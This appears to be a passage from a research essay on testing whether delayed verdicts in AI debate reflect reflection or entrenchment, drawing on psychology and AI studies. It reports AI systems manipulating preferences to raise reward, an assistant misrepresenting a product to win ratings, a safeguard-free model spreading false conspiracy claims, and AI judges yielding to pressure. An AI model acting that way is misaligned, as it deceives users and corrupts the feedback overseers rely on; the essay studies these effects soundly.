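In bargaining, the delay is meant to remove anger. But a calm judge's preferences can also shift temporarily, because making a hard choice changes how she sees the considerations behind it. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) studied this in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, using imaginary job offers. One job had a short commute and a private office, while the other had better pay and more holiday but a longer commute and a cubicle.

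Students rated each of these features before they knew about the jobs, again just after choosing, and once more after a delay. Their ratings shifted to support the choice they made. Someone who took the better-paid job, for instance, tended to mind the cubicle less than before. Earlier experiments had found that most of this shift happens before people announce a decision, so it isn't only a way of justifying the choice afterwards. Simon and colleagues think the shift helps people decide by turning a near-tie into a clear preference.

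The table shows how strongly the average ratings favoured the job each student chose, on a scale from −5 to +5. The second experiment included another pair of jobs.

| Experiment | Before | At the decision | After the delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 28 students | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1 week |
| Second, 82 students, same jobs | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 | under 15 minutes |
| Second, other jobs | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 | 10 minutes |

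Simon and colleagues stress that in the second experiment, ratings had returned to their starting level within 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers, but the exception was the largest group, the people who chose the better-paid job. Across everyone who faced that choice, about 90% of the shift in ratings remained after the delay, compared with about a quarter for the other pair of jobs. In the first experiment, the shift had disappeared after a week, but how fast it fades is an open question.

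The wording of the questions may explain part of the pattern. The questions at the time of the decision named the job, so a student could rate the cubicle with the good salary in mind. The questions before and afterwards were about cubicles in general. This difference would make ratings rise and then fall even if nobody's preferences had changed. It can't be the whole explanation, because the largest group's ratings stayed high when the general wording returned.

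The students also learned before the last ratings that both jobs had disappeared. Simon and colleagues expect a shift to last longer when a person keeps returning to the decision, as a driver does when she regrets her choice of car every time she fills the tank. A judge who cycles past the city's traffic every morning may likewise keep returning to the car ban.

Sharot and colleagues' holiday experiment seems to conflict with these results, since more than two years later people still favoured the destinations they had chosen. Lee and Holyoak (2024) call the immediate effect of a choice on ratings highly robust, so the disagreement is mainly about how long the effect lasts. The results may differ partly because Sharot's participants rated whole options, while Simon's rated features of the options. A judge could still favour the ban after returning to her usual view of how much quiet streets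 matter.

The effect of choosing again is perhaps more important for a delayed verdict. In the experiments in *The Elasticity of Preferences*, people repeated the same choice six to eight weeks later. Their preferences had returned almost to where they started, then shifted again to support the second choice, whichever option they picked. So a judge who answers the car-ban question a second time may be just as sure as before, and may find that the considerations support her answer just as consistently, even if she has reversed it. Her confidence in the later verdict is therefore no evidence that it is better than the first.

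### The case for the later judgment

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gives more weight to considered judgments, which people make when their moral abilities are most likely to work without distortion. He sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The remaining judgments are the starting point for the reflective equilibrium that Irving and Askell take as an ideal. Rawls's 1951 paper "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" also required stability, meaning that competent judges give the same answer to similar cases at different times.

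A week's wait can help with several of these conditions. The debater is no longer there to press the judge, the ambulance story is less shocking, and she has had time to notice that nobody mentioned delivery vans. If she was flustered during the debate, there is more reason to treat her later verdict as her considered one.

Still, Rawls's conditions describe the circumstances of a judgment, and the date is only a rough guide to those. A judge who was calm and careful straight after the debate already met them. If she gives her delayed verdict an hour after a car has knocked her off her bicycle, the later judgment is the distorted one. A team that relies on Rawls's argument should therefore ask judges on both occasions how upset or hurried they feel. Oechssler and colleagues asked about anger only once, at the end. Even a day later, people with the unfair offer reported more anger than people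 with the fair one, but a single measurement can't show how much the anger had faded.

### The case against it

During the wait, the judge also forgets some of what she knew. If she changed her mind because she had forgotten the figures on the permit backlog, her first verdict was better informed.

Whether waiting improves a verdict depends on which influence fades faster. Suppose the reasons in the debate push her 10 points towards "no" and the delivery pushes her 14 points towards "yes", so that she votes yes. After the wait, a share r of the first influence and a share s of the second remain. The balance is then

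14s − 10r

and she votes no only if s is less than about 0.71 times r. If both influences have halved, she is 2 points in favour of the ban and still gives the wrong verdict, by this measure. If half of the reasons' influence remains but only 30% of the delivery's, she is 0.8 points against and has corrected herself. But suppose the reasons had been the stronger influence, at 14 points to 10, and she had rightly voted no. If the dry figures now fade to 30% while the vivid story keeps half its force, the wait turns a good verdict into a bad one.

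Nobody has measured how quickly a judge's feelings fade after an AI debate, or how quickly the judge forgets the reasons. The usual argument for cooling off assumes that feelings fade and reasons stay. That may hold for anger at an unfair offer, where the responder still has the offer in front of her when she decides again, but a debate judge answering from memory, without the transcript, may forget the reasons too.

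A more basic objection is that the debate may have changed the judge who gives the later verdict. Suppose the "yes" debater persuaded her to think of streets mainly as places where children play. After three weeks of noticing children and cars, she sincerely agrees, and so the ban looks obviously right to her. The pressure and excitement of the debate are gone, and she might meet all of Rawls's conditions. But if asked whether the debate improved her judgment, she would answer by standards that the debate helped to form.

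### When an AI system can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a person's preferences can change over time and an AI system's actions can influence them. Designers of AI systems commonly assume that preferences are fixed and that the system only has to learn and satisfy them. When preferences can change, the designer also has to decide which ones the system should satisfy.

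An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard. Before the debate, the judge would rate life in the city at 40 out of 100 with the ban and 60 without it. After a debater has tried to persuade her, she would rate it at 90 with the ban and 30 without it.

| Whose ratings count | Leave her as she is, no ban | Change her mind, then ban cars |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier ratings | 60 | 40 |
| Her later ratings, whatever they turn out to be | 60 | 90 |

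An AI system rewarded according to her later ratings has an incentive to change her, because it can raise its score by making her easier to please as well as by improving the city. If it is rewarded according to her earlier ratings, it has no incentive to manipulate her, but also none to teach her anything. She may have given the ban only 40 because she thought it would cut disabled residents off from the hospital, before the debater showed her a permit scheme that works. In that case, using her earlier ratings would mean relying on a mistake she has since corrected.

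The four numbers are the same whether the debater used a working permit scheme or a misleading story, so no rule based only on the ratings and their dates can distinguish the two. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what an aligned system should aim for when preferences change. They find that each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or makes the system so cautious that it gives up useful influence too.

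One of the eight uses the preferences people would have developed without the system's influence, much as a control group shows what judges would have thought without the debate. This is a helpful baseline for measuring persuasion, but it isn't a neutral standard of value, because a person who never reads the debate is still influenced by her neighbours and car advertisements, and she may never hear about the permit scheme.

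The problem is less severe for the factual parts of a verdict, since the permit office can settle whether the judge's earlier or later belief about the backlog was right. But if she now cares more about children's play and less about shopkeepers' trade, her new priorities aren't justified just because they came later.

### Waiting for the outcome

Looking back is appealing partly because waiting can let people see what happened. A buyer whose new vacuum cleaner breaks on the tenth day learns something she could not have worked out by reflection on the first. Feedback given once the consequences are known is called hindsight feedback. A week between two verdicts on the car ban normally provides no such feedback, because the city has not banned cars yet.

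*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to training AI systems. When people rate an AI's advice immediately, they have to guess how it will turn out, so a system can earn a good rating by leading them to expect a good outcome instead of producing one. A shopping assistant might claim that a television has a feature it lacks, and the customer stays satisfied until she tries to use that feature. Liang and colleagues therefore show raters the likely consequences before asking for a rating. They simulate these consequences because waiting for real ones would make training very slow. In their user study, people reached their goals more often and were more satisfied with systems trained this way than with systems trained on immediate ratings.

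A simulation is easier to trust for a television than for a car ban. Whether the television has a feature is a matter of fact, but simulating the ban requires an assumption about how many drivers would switch to the bus, and the debaters may have disagreed about that number. If the model that argued for the ban also simulates its effects, the simulation repeats that model's argument to the judge.

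Real outcomes have drawbacks too. Two years after a car ban, the judge could look up ambulance response times and count the empty shops, but she could not see how the city would have done without the ban. She might also give the outcome too much weight. In experiments by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), people rated the same decision as better thought out when it ended well, although the decision-maker could not have known how it would end. Living with the ban could also change what she wants. Someone who has sold her car and moved closer to work may honestly rate the new city at 90, and we would again have to decide whose ratings should count.

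Hindsight also conflicts with the purpose of a delayed re-judging test. The team needs as little news as possible during the wait to measure how much persuasion has faded, but a better-informed verdict requires that news. It could do both by taking the delayed verdict first, then showing every judge the same new evidence, such as results from a trial ban on a few streets, and asking again.

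## Tests that separate reflection from entrenchment

Two verdicts alone can't show which judges respond to evidence, so the team has to change something else, such as what it asks on the day of the debate or what judges read before answering again. For example, it can show every judge the results of a trial ban on a few streets before asking the car-ban question again.

### Skipping the immediate verdict

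The simplest change is to have a random half of the judges read the debate without giving an immediate verdict, then ask all the judges for a verdict three weeks later. If judges hold their verdicts because of the reasons they read, the two halves should give similar verdicts. If giving a verdict itself makes judges stick to it, persuasion should last longer among those who gave one immediately.

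A balanced debate could hide this effect, because commitment would hold some judges to yes and others to no. The team therefore needs the two versions of the debate with the same facts, one with better delivery on the yes side and the other with better delivery on the no side. Suppose that among judges who gave an immediate verdict, 52% of those who read one version favour the ban three weeks later, compared with 44% of those who read the other. Among judges who gave no immediate verdict, the figures are 49% and 46%. Commitment would then account for 5 of the 8 points. With 2,000 judges in total, however, the 5-point estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the team would do better to compare 0-to-100 ratings and adjust for prior views.

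*Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* reports a laboratory version of this comparison. People followed a stream of evidence and made an estimate at the end. Partway through, they either judged the evidence so far or made an unrelated response. Early evidence had more weight in the final estimate if they had made a judgment, while late evidence had more weight if they had made the unrelated response. People who had made a judgment were also less sensitive to later evidence, especially if it contradicted that judgment.

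The unrelated response is worth copying because a judge who gives a verdict has to think back over the debate, and this extra thought could make her opinion last even if she feels no commitment to it. The team could ask the other half of the judges to list the topics the debaters covered, which takes similar effort but doesn't require choosing a side.

Finding no difference between the halves would not establish reflection. Some judges make up their minds without being asked, so both halves may be committed. Commitment may also work through what people choose to read afterwards. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, an earlier choice made people less likely to change their minds when they could pick which evidence to look at, but not when the experimenters fixed what they saw. A judge who reads nothing about cars during the wait might therefore show much less commitment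 than one who follows the local news. A judge who votes yes because she cycles to work will probably do so whether or not anyone asks her on the day.

### Strong and weak counterarguments

To detect that kind of loyalty, the team can follow the delayed verdict by showing each judge a new argument against her position, chosen at random to be strong or weak. Judges who favour the ban read an argument against it, and judges who oppose it read an argument for it. The strong argument against the ban presents staffing figures showing that the permit office can't clear its backlog for five years. The weak one, of the same length, reports that a well-known columnist dislikes bicycles. All the judges then rate the ban again.

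Suppose reflective judges move 20 points after the strong argument and 3 after the weak one, while entrenched judges move 3 points after either. Pliable judges, who go along with whatever they read last, move 15 points after either. The useful measure is the difference between the two movements, which is 17 points for the reflective judges and zero for the others. If the team used only the strong argument, it would confuse pliable judges with reflective ones.

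People seem to respond to argument. In *Just the Facts*, an AI barred from using evidence or reasoned argument reduced belief in conspiracy theories by only 3.8 points, whereas roughly halving the length of the standard AI's messages made no detectable difference to how much it reduced belief.

But an argument that only looks sound can persuade as well as one that is. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. More than a quarter of the checkable claims in favour of the theories were plainly false, yet participants rated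 the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than those against. A fair test therefore also needs a weak argument that looks strong, such as a precise figure that contradicts a document the judge can open, because otherwise the test may only measure whether she likes statistics.

The team could also take a reason away. In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, the average opinion of 876 people moved from 4.08 to 4.82 after they read misinformation, and only back to 4.62 after a retraction, so nearly three quarters of the shift remained. Correction worked much better in Costello and colleagues' first experiment. After the misleading conversations, a second conversation rebutted each of the AI's false claims and told people that the AI had misled them. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started, though people may have been reacting to the admission as much as to the reasons.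 Both corrections came minutes after the misinformation, so they don't show whether people would give up a week-old belief as easily.

The test can misclassify a reflective judge as entrenched if she has already considered the strong argument and answered it. To reduce this risk, the team should use information that wasn't available during the debate and ask her why her view didn't change. The team also can't define a strong argument as one that persuades people, because that would make the test circular. It can check an argument about the backlog against the figures. For a claim about how much children's play matters, the best it can do may be to ask supporters and opponents of the ban whether they both consider the point relevant.

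### Restating the losing side's case

A judge who weighed the hospital objection before voting yes should be able to state it well, including the backlog and what would have made the objection decisive. An entrenched judge is more likely to write that opponents of the ban just love their cars. People who don't know how a judge voted can score her answer by checking whether it contains the losing side's main argument. In a stricter version, the judges' statements are mixed with those of real opponents, and other opponents try to pick out the imitations. If they can't, the judges understand the other side well.

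This test depends heavily on abilities that have little to do with reflection. A trained debater can argue well for a position she has never considered holding. A less articulate judge may have thought hard about the objection but remember only her conclusion three weeks later. The control group should take the test too, since many people can describe the case against a car ban without having read a debate about it.

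Restating the opposing reasons may change the judge's verdict, as giving arguments did in the choice-blindness experiment, so the team should collect the delayed verdict first. Even then, a good restatement shows only that the judge knows those reasons, not that her verdict depends on them.

### Related questions that nobody debated

The team can test that dependence by asking about a second city with the same traffic but no permit scheme for disabled residents. A judge who voted yes because permits answered the hospital objection should now hesitate, while one who supports car bans out of loyalty will say yes again. The team can then ask about a third city, which issues permits the same day, to check whether the judge who hesitated has simply become more cautious with each question.

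Carro and colleagues tested whether the effect of a debate spreads to related questions. Of their 507 human judges, 92 answered the same question before and after a debate about unfamiliar science or technology, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Another 89 answered a different question afterwards. For example, after a debate about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the second figure was not significantly better than guessing (interval 49% to 67%).

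Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because final accuracy was about the same in both conditions. But that comparison is too imprecise to rule out a difference of more than ten points either way. The judges also answered one question before the debate and a different one after it. The second may just have been easier, and no group answered it without reading a debate. Confidence rose by about 10 points on the debated question but only 4 on the related one, and the smaller rise was not significant.

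Even a clear gain would not have shown that judges had reflected. The debaters had to argue from a general position, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and the right answer to each related question fitted that position. A judge who had accepted the position could answer correctly without weighing anything else. In the three-city version, a judge who stays loyal to a side gives a different answer from one who attends to the reasons.

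False beliefs can also spread. In an exploratory analysis, Costello and colleagues found that conversations promoting one conspiracy theory also raised belief in theories nobody had mentioned. Failure to transfer is equally hard to interpret, because answering the related question may require facts that the debate never supplied.

### Questions with known answers

A reflective judge can still be wrong. To find out whether waiting makes verdicts more accurate, researchers need questions with documented answers, and they must track the judges the debate corrected separately from those it misled.

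Counting corrections and new errors separately can considerably change how a result is interpreted. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges with mainstream beliefs, almost all of debate's advantage over consultancy came from misleading them less often. Debate turned a right answer into a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions, against 22.9% for consultancy. Debate turned a wrong answer into a right one in 15.5% of sessions, and consultancy did so in 15.4%.

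Suppose a debate corrects 20 judges in 100 and misleads 10, a net gain of 10 correct answers. The table shows what could be left after three weeks.

| What survives | Corrections | Errors | Net gain | Surviving changes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (the day of the debate) | 20 | 10 | 10 | 67% |
| 70% of corrections, 30% of errors | 14 | 3 | 11 | 82% |
| 60% of corrections, 40% of errors | 12 | 4 | 8 | 75% |
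| 40% of both | 8 | 4 | 4 | 67% |

In general, if the debate corrects C judges and misleads E, and the shares that survive are c and e, the net gain after the wait is

cC − eE

and waiting raises it only if more errors than corrections disappear, or (1 − e)E > (1 − c)C. In the second row, 7 errors and 6 corrections disappear, so accuracy rises slightly. In the third row, truth outlasts error and accuracy still falls, because there were twice as many corrections to lose. When a debate does more good than harm, then, truth has to outlast error by a wide enough margin.

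Accuracy has little room to improve during a wait after a debate as helpful as Carro and colleagues'. Of the 92 judges who answered the debated question again, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. Even if all 4 errors disappeared during the wait, accuracy would fall if more than 4 of the 19 corrections disappeared too. Consultancy misled more mainstream judges than it corrected, so their accuracy would improve even if both kinds of change faded at the same rate.

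The last column suggests that a team could also use the wait as a filter, keeping only the changes of mind that survive it. If correct changes survive more often than mistaken ones, even slightly, the surviving changes are more likely to be correct than the original set was. The team would have fewer usable verdicts but could trust them more.

Errors in a debate can also mislead people other than the judge. *Beyond Detection* (2025) tested a fact-checking system in which AI agents debate whether a claim is true. When the system got a claim wrong, its explanation made readers less accurate, and it could undermine a correct verdict from the fact-checking site Snopes shown beside it.

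The main weakness of known-answer questions is that they may not resemble the car ban. A judge can correct a false belief about masks by reading a newspaper, but can't look up the right answer about the ban. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that feedback makes a large difference. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that, depending on the group, was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. A team should therefore withhold the answers until the judges have given their delayed verdicts. Otherwise the judges will have had help that nobody can offer on a question of value.

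### Whether truth outlasts error

No experiment appears to have measured both survival rates after an AI debate. One obstacle is researchers' duty to correct people they have deceived. Costello and colleagues corrected their participants in the same session, so their data can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. A team could wait until after the delayed verdict to correct judges if it used harmless questions and warned them at the start that some claims would be false.

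Research on fact-checks doesn't support the assumption that truth lasts longer. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports an experiment in which separate groups read false claims, fact-checks of those claims, or both, then rated their belief in the claims immediately or after a delay. People who had read neither gave an average rating of 4.29.

| What people read | Belief immediately | Belief after the delay |
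|---|---|---|
| False claim only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| Fact-check only | 2.37 | 3.99 |
| False claim and fact-check | 1.92 | 3.82 |

At first, people found the uncorrected claims no more convincing than unfamiliar ones, but after the delay they found them more convincing. Most of the fact-checks' benefit disappeared over the same period. The fact-checks were still worthwhile, because people who had read both the claims and the fact-checks believed the claims less than people who had read only the claims.

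*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found a similar imbalance in an experiment with about 600 people, where the effect of corrections shrank more after a delay than the effect of the misinformation itself. Partial eta squared, the share of variation an influence accounts for once the other influences are set aside, fell from 0.49 to 0.07 for corrections and from 0.43 to 0.15 for misinformation.

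But corrections may not be especially fragile. In *Processing political misinformation*, people read explanations that either corrected false claims or confirmed true ones, and both kinds of belief change weakened over one week. A judge who comes to believe something true because of a debate could lose that belief in the same way, even if no false claim competes with it.

*Debriefing works* reports a more encouraging result. Participants read fabricated news stories and then learned that the stories were false. Their average truthfulness rating for the stories fell from 28.9 at first to 20.6 at a later follow-up, where they also rated the familiar fabrications lower than new ones. The researchers' unambiguous statement evidently had a lasting effect, but a debater's rebuttal is easier to doubt because the judge knows that the debater wants to win.

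In both experiments in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, people drifted back towards believing false headlines after every type of correction, but least when the correction labelled both the false detail and the true one. A debater who wants her rebuttal to last should therefore repeat the claim about the ambulance, label it false, and label the roadworks as the true detail beside it. People probably drift back partly because they forget the correction. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections* describes earlier findings that older adults returned to corrected myths more than younger adults did and remembered the corrections less well.

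Most of this research pairs a false claim with a short correction, whereas a debate judge reads several rounds of reasons for the truth. Those reasons might make a correct verdict last longer. Costello and colleagues found that 16% of the people the AI argued out of a conspiracy theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those it argued into one. A shift that large could fade considerably without disappearing. But nobody followed up with these people, and until someone measures how quickly both kinds of shift fade, a team has no good basis for treating the delayed verdict as more accurate.

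### What replaces a wait for an AI judge

Waiting does nothing to an AI judge, so a team has to test its verdict some other way. One option is a fresh context, a new session with none of the earlier conversation. Supplying the full transcript again only measures how consistently the model answers the same prompt, while supplying nothing removes the debate's influence and leaves the model to answer from its training. It might be more useful to supply a neutral summary of each side's reasons. If the verdict stays the same without the original wording of the ambulance story, the model probably didn't need that wording to reach it. A summary could leave out a good reason, though, so the team should try several.

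A second option is to keep the conversation going with unrelated tasks. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked small models for their views on controversial claims, tried to change them, and asked again. After eight unrelated questions and answers, they asked a third time. The table compares an appeal to authority with a baseline that used no persuasion tactic.

| Model | Condition | Changed and stayed changed | Changed, then went back | Never changed |
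|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Baseline | 51.5% | 28.6% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Authority | 69.4% | 20.9% | 9.7% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Baseline | 32.7% | 5.6% | 61.7% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Authority | 43.9% | 6.6% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Baseline | 86.7% | 0.5% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Authority | 75.0% | 0.5% | 24.5% |

Most of the lasting changes would probably have happened without the appeal to authority, and with Llama the appeal made them less common. For GPT-4.1 nano, the appeal added 10 percentage points to the immediate changes and 18 to the lasting ones. The usual formula would put retention at about 175%, because changes made without the appeal were more likely to reverse. Tests of AI judges therefore need a control condition as much as tests of human judges do.

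The argument and the model's earlier answers stayed in its context throughout the eight questions, so a stable answer could simply match the earlier text. Repeating the test in a fresh context would help rule this out. Persuasion can also affect a model in ways its verdict doesn't show. When GPT-4.1 nano did web research on another subject, it took 56% longer after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one, and its activity rose whether or not its opinion had changed.

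The third option is pushback, or challenging the verdict directly. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine leading models on 14 judging tasks, such as spotting toxic or AI-written text. The judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers only repeated the question or made trivial changes to it. Scripted pushback over several turns changed 25% to 71%, and an AI persuader that adapted its arguments changed 62% to 91%. Claude 4.6 Opus changed 2% of its verdicts under repetition, the lowest rate of any judge, but 44% under sustained pressure. Consistency under repetition is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will handle a challenge. The researchers had picked difficult items, which raised the rates for scripted pushback.

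The scripted challenges included a counterargument and an invented report that three independent reviewers disagreed with the verdict. The report changed more verdicts than the counterargument in all 14 tasks. This suggests that the models gave more weight to the reviewers' agreement than to the argument, though a judge that could not check the report might reasonably take three independent reviewers seriously.

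Of the verdicts that changed under scripted pushback, 56% to 63% moved away from the right answer, and with the adaptive persuader 70% did. *Jagged Judges* concludes that the models' tendency to give in overpowers accurate reassessment. The conclusion about accuracy is sound, but these percentages don't show that the models were insensitive to the truth. Pushback always opposes the first verdict, so if a judge starts out mostly right, most of the verdicts being challenged are right. If it is right 75% of the time and gives up right and wrong verdicts equally often, 75% of its changes will be for the worse. If only 60% of its changes are for the worse, it has given up wrong verdicts twice as readily as right ones. To measure sensitivity to good reasons, a team should compare those two rates, and compare good and bad arguments delivered with the same insistence.

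Other judges can exert similar pressure. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts, after instructing each copy to start from a true or a false general belief. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, against 8.2% for those in the majority. Minority judges who were right changed their answer more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%). In panels that mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed, with rates of 18.7% for minority judges who were right and 25.8% for those who were wrong. A team that uses discussion as pushback should therefore avoid filling the panel with copies of one model.

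### Combining the verdicts with the tests

The team can compare how stable a group's verdicts are with how sensitive they are to good reasons, whether the judges are human or AI. The test with strong and weak counterarguments measures sensitivity most directly, and the team can use the related questions to check the result. The table gives the most likely explanation for each combination of stability and sensitivity. The table is safer to apply to groups than to a single judge, because individual answers are so noisy.

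| | Good reasons move the judges more than bad ones | Good and bad reasons have the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stable verdict | Reflection: they have kept a verdict that they would give up for a better argument | Entrenchment if neither kind moves them; if both do, they are pliable and nobody has challenged them yet |
| Changed verdict | Reconsideration: they found a better reason, or the delivery lost its hold and the reasons remained | Drift: they were close to undecided, forgot the arguments or followed whatever they heard last |
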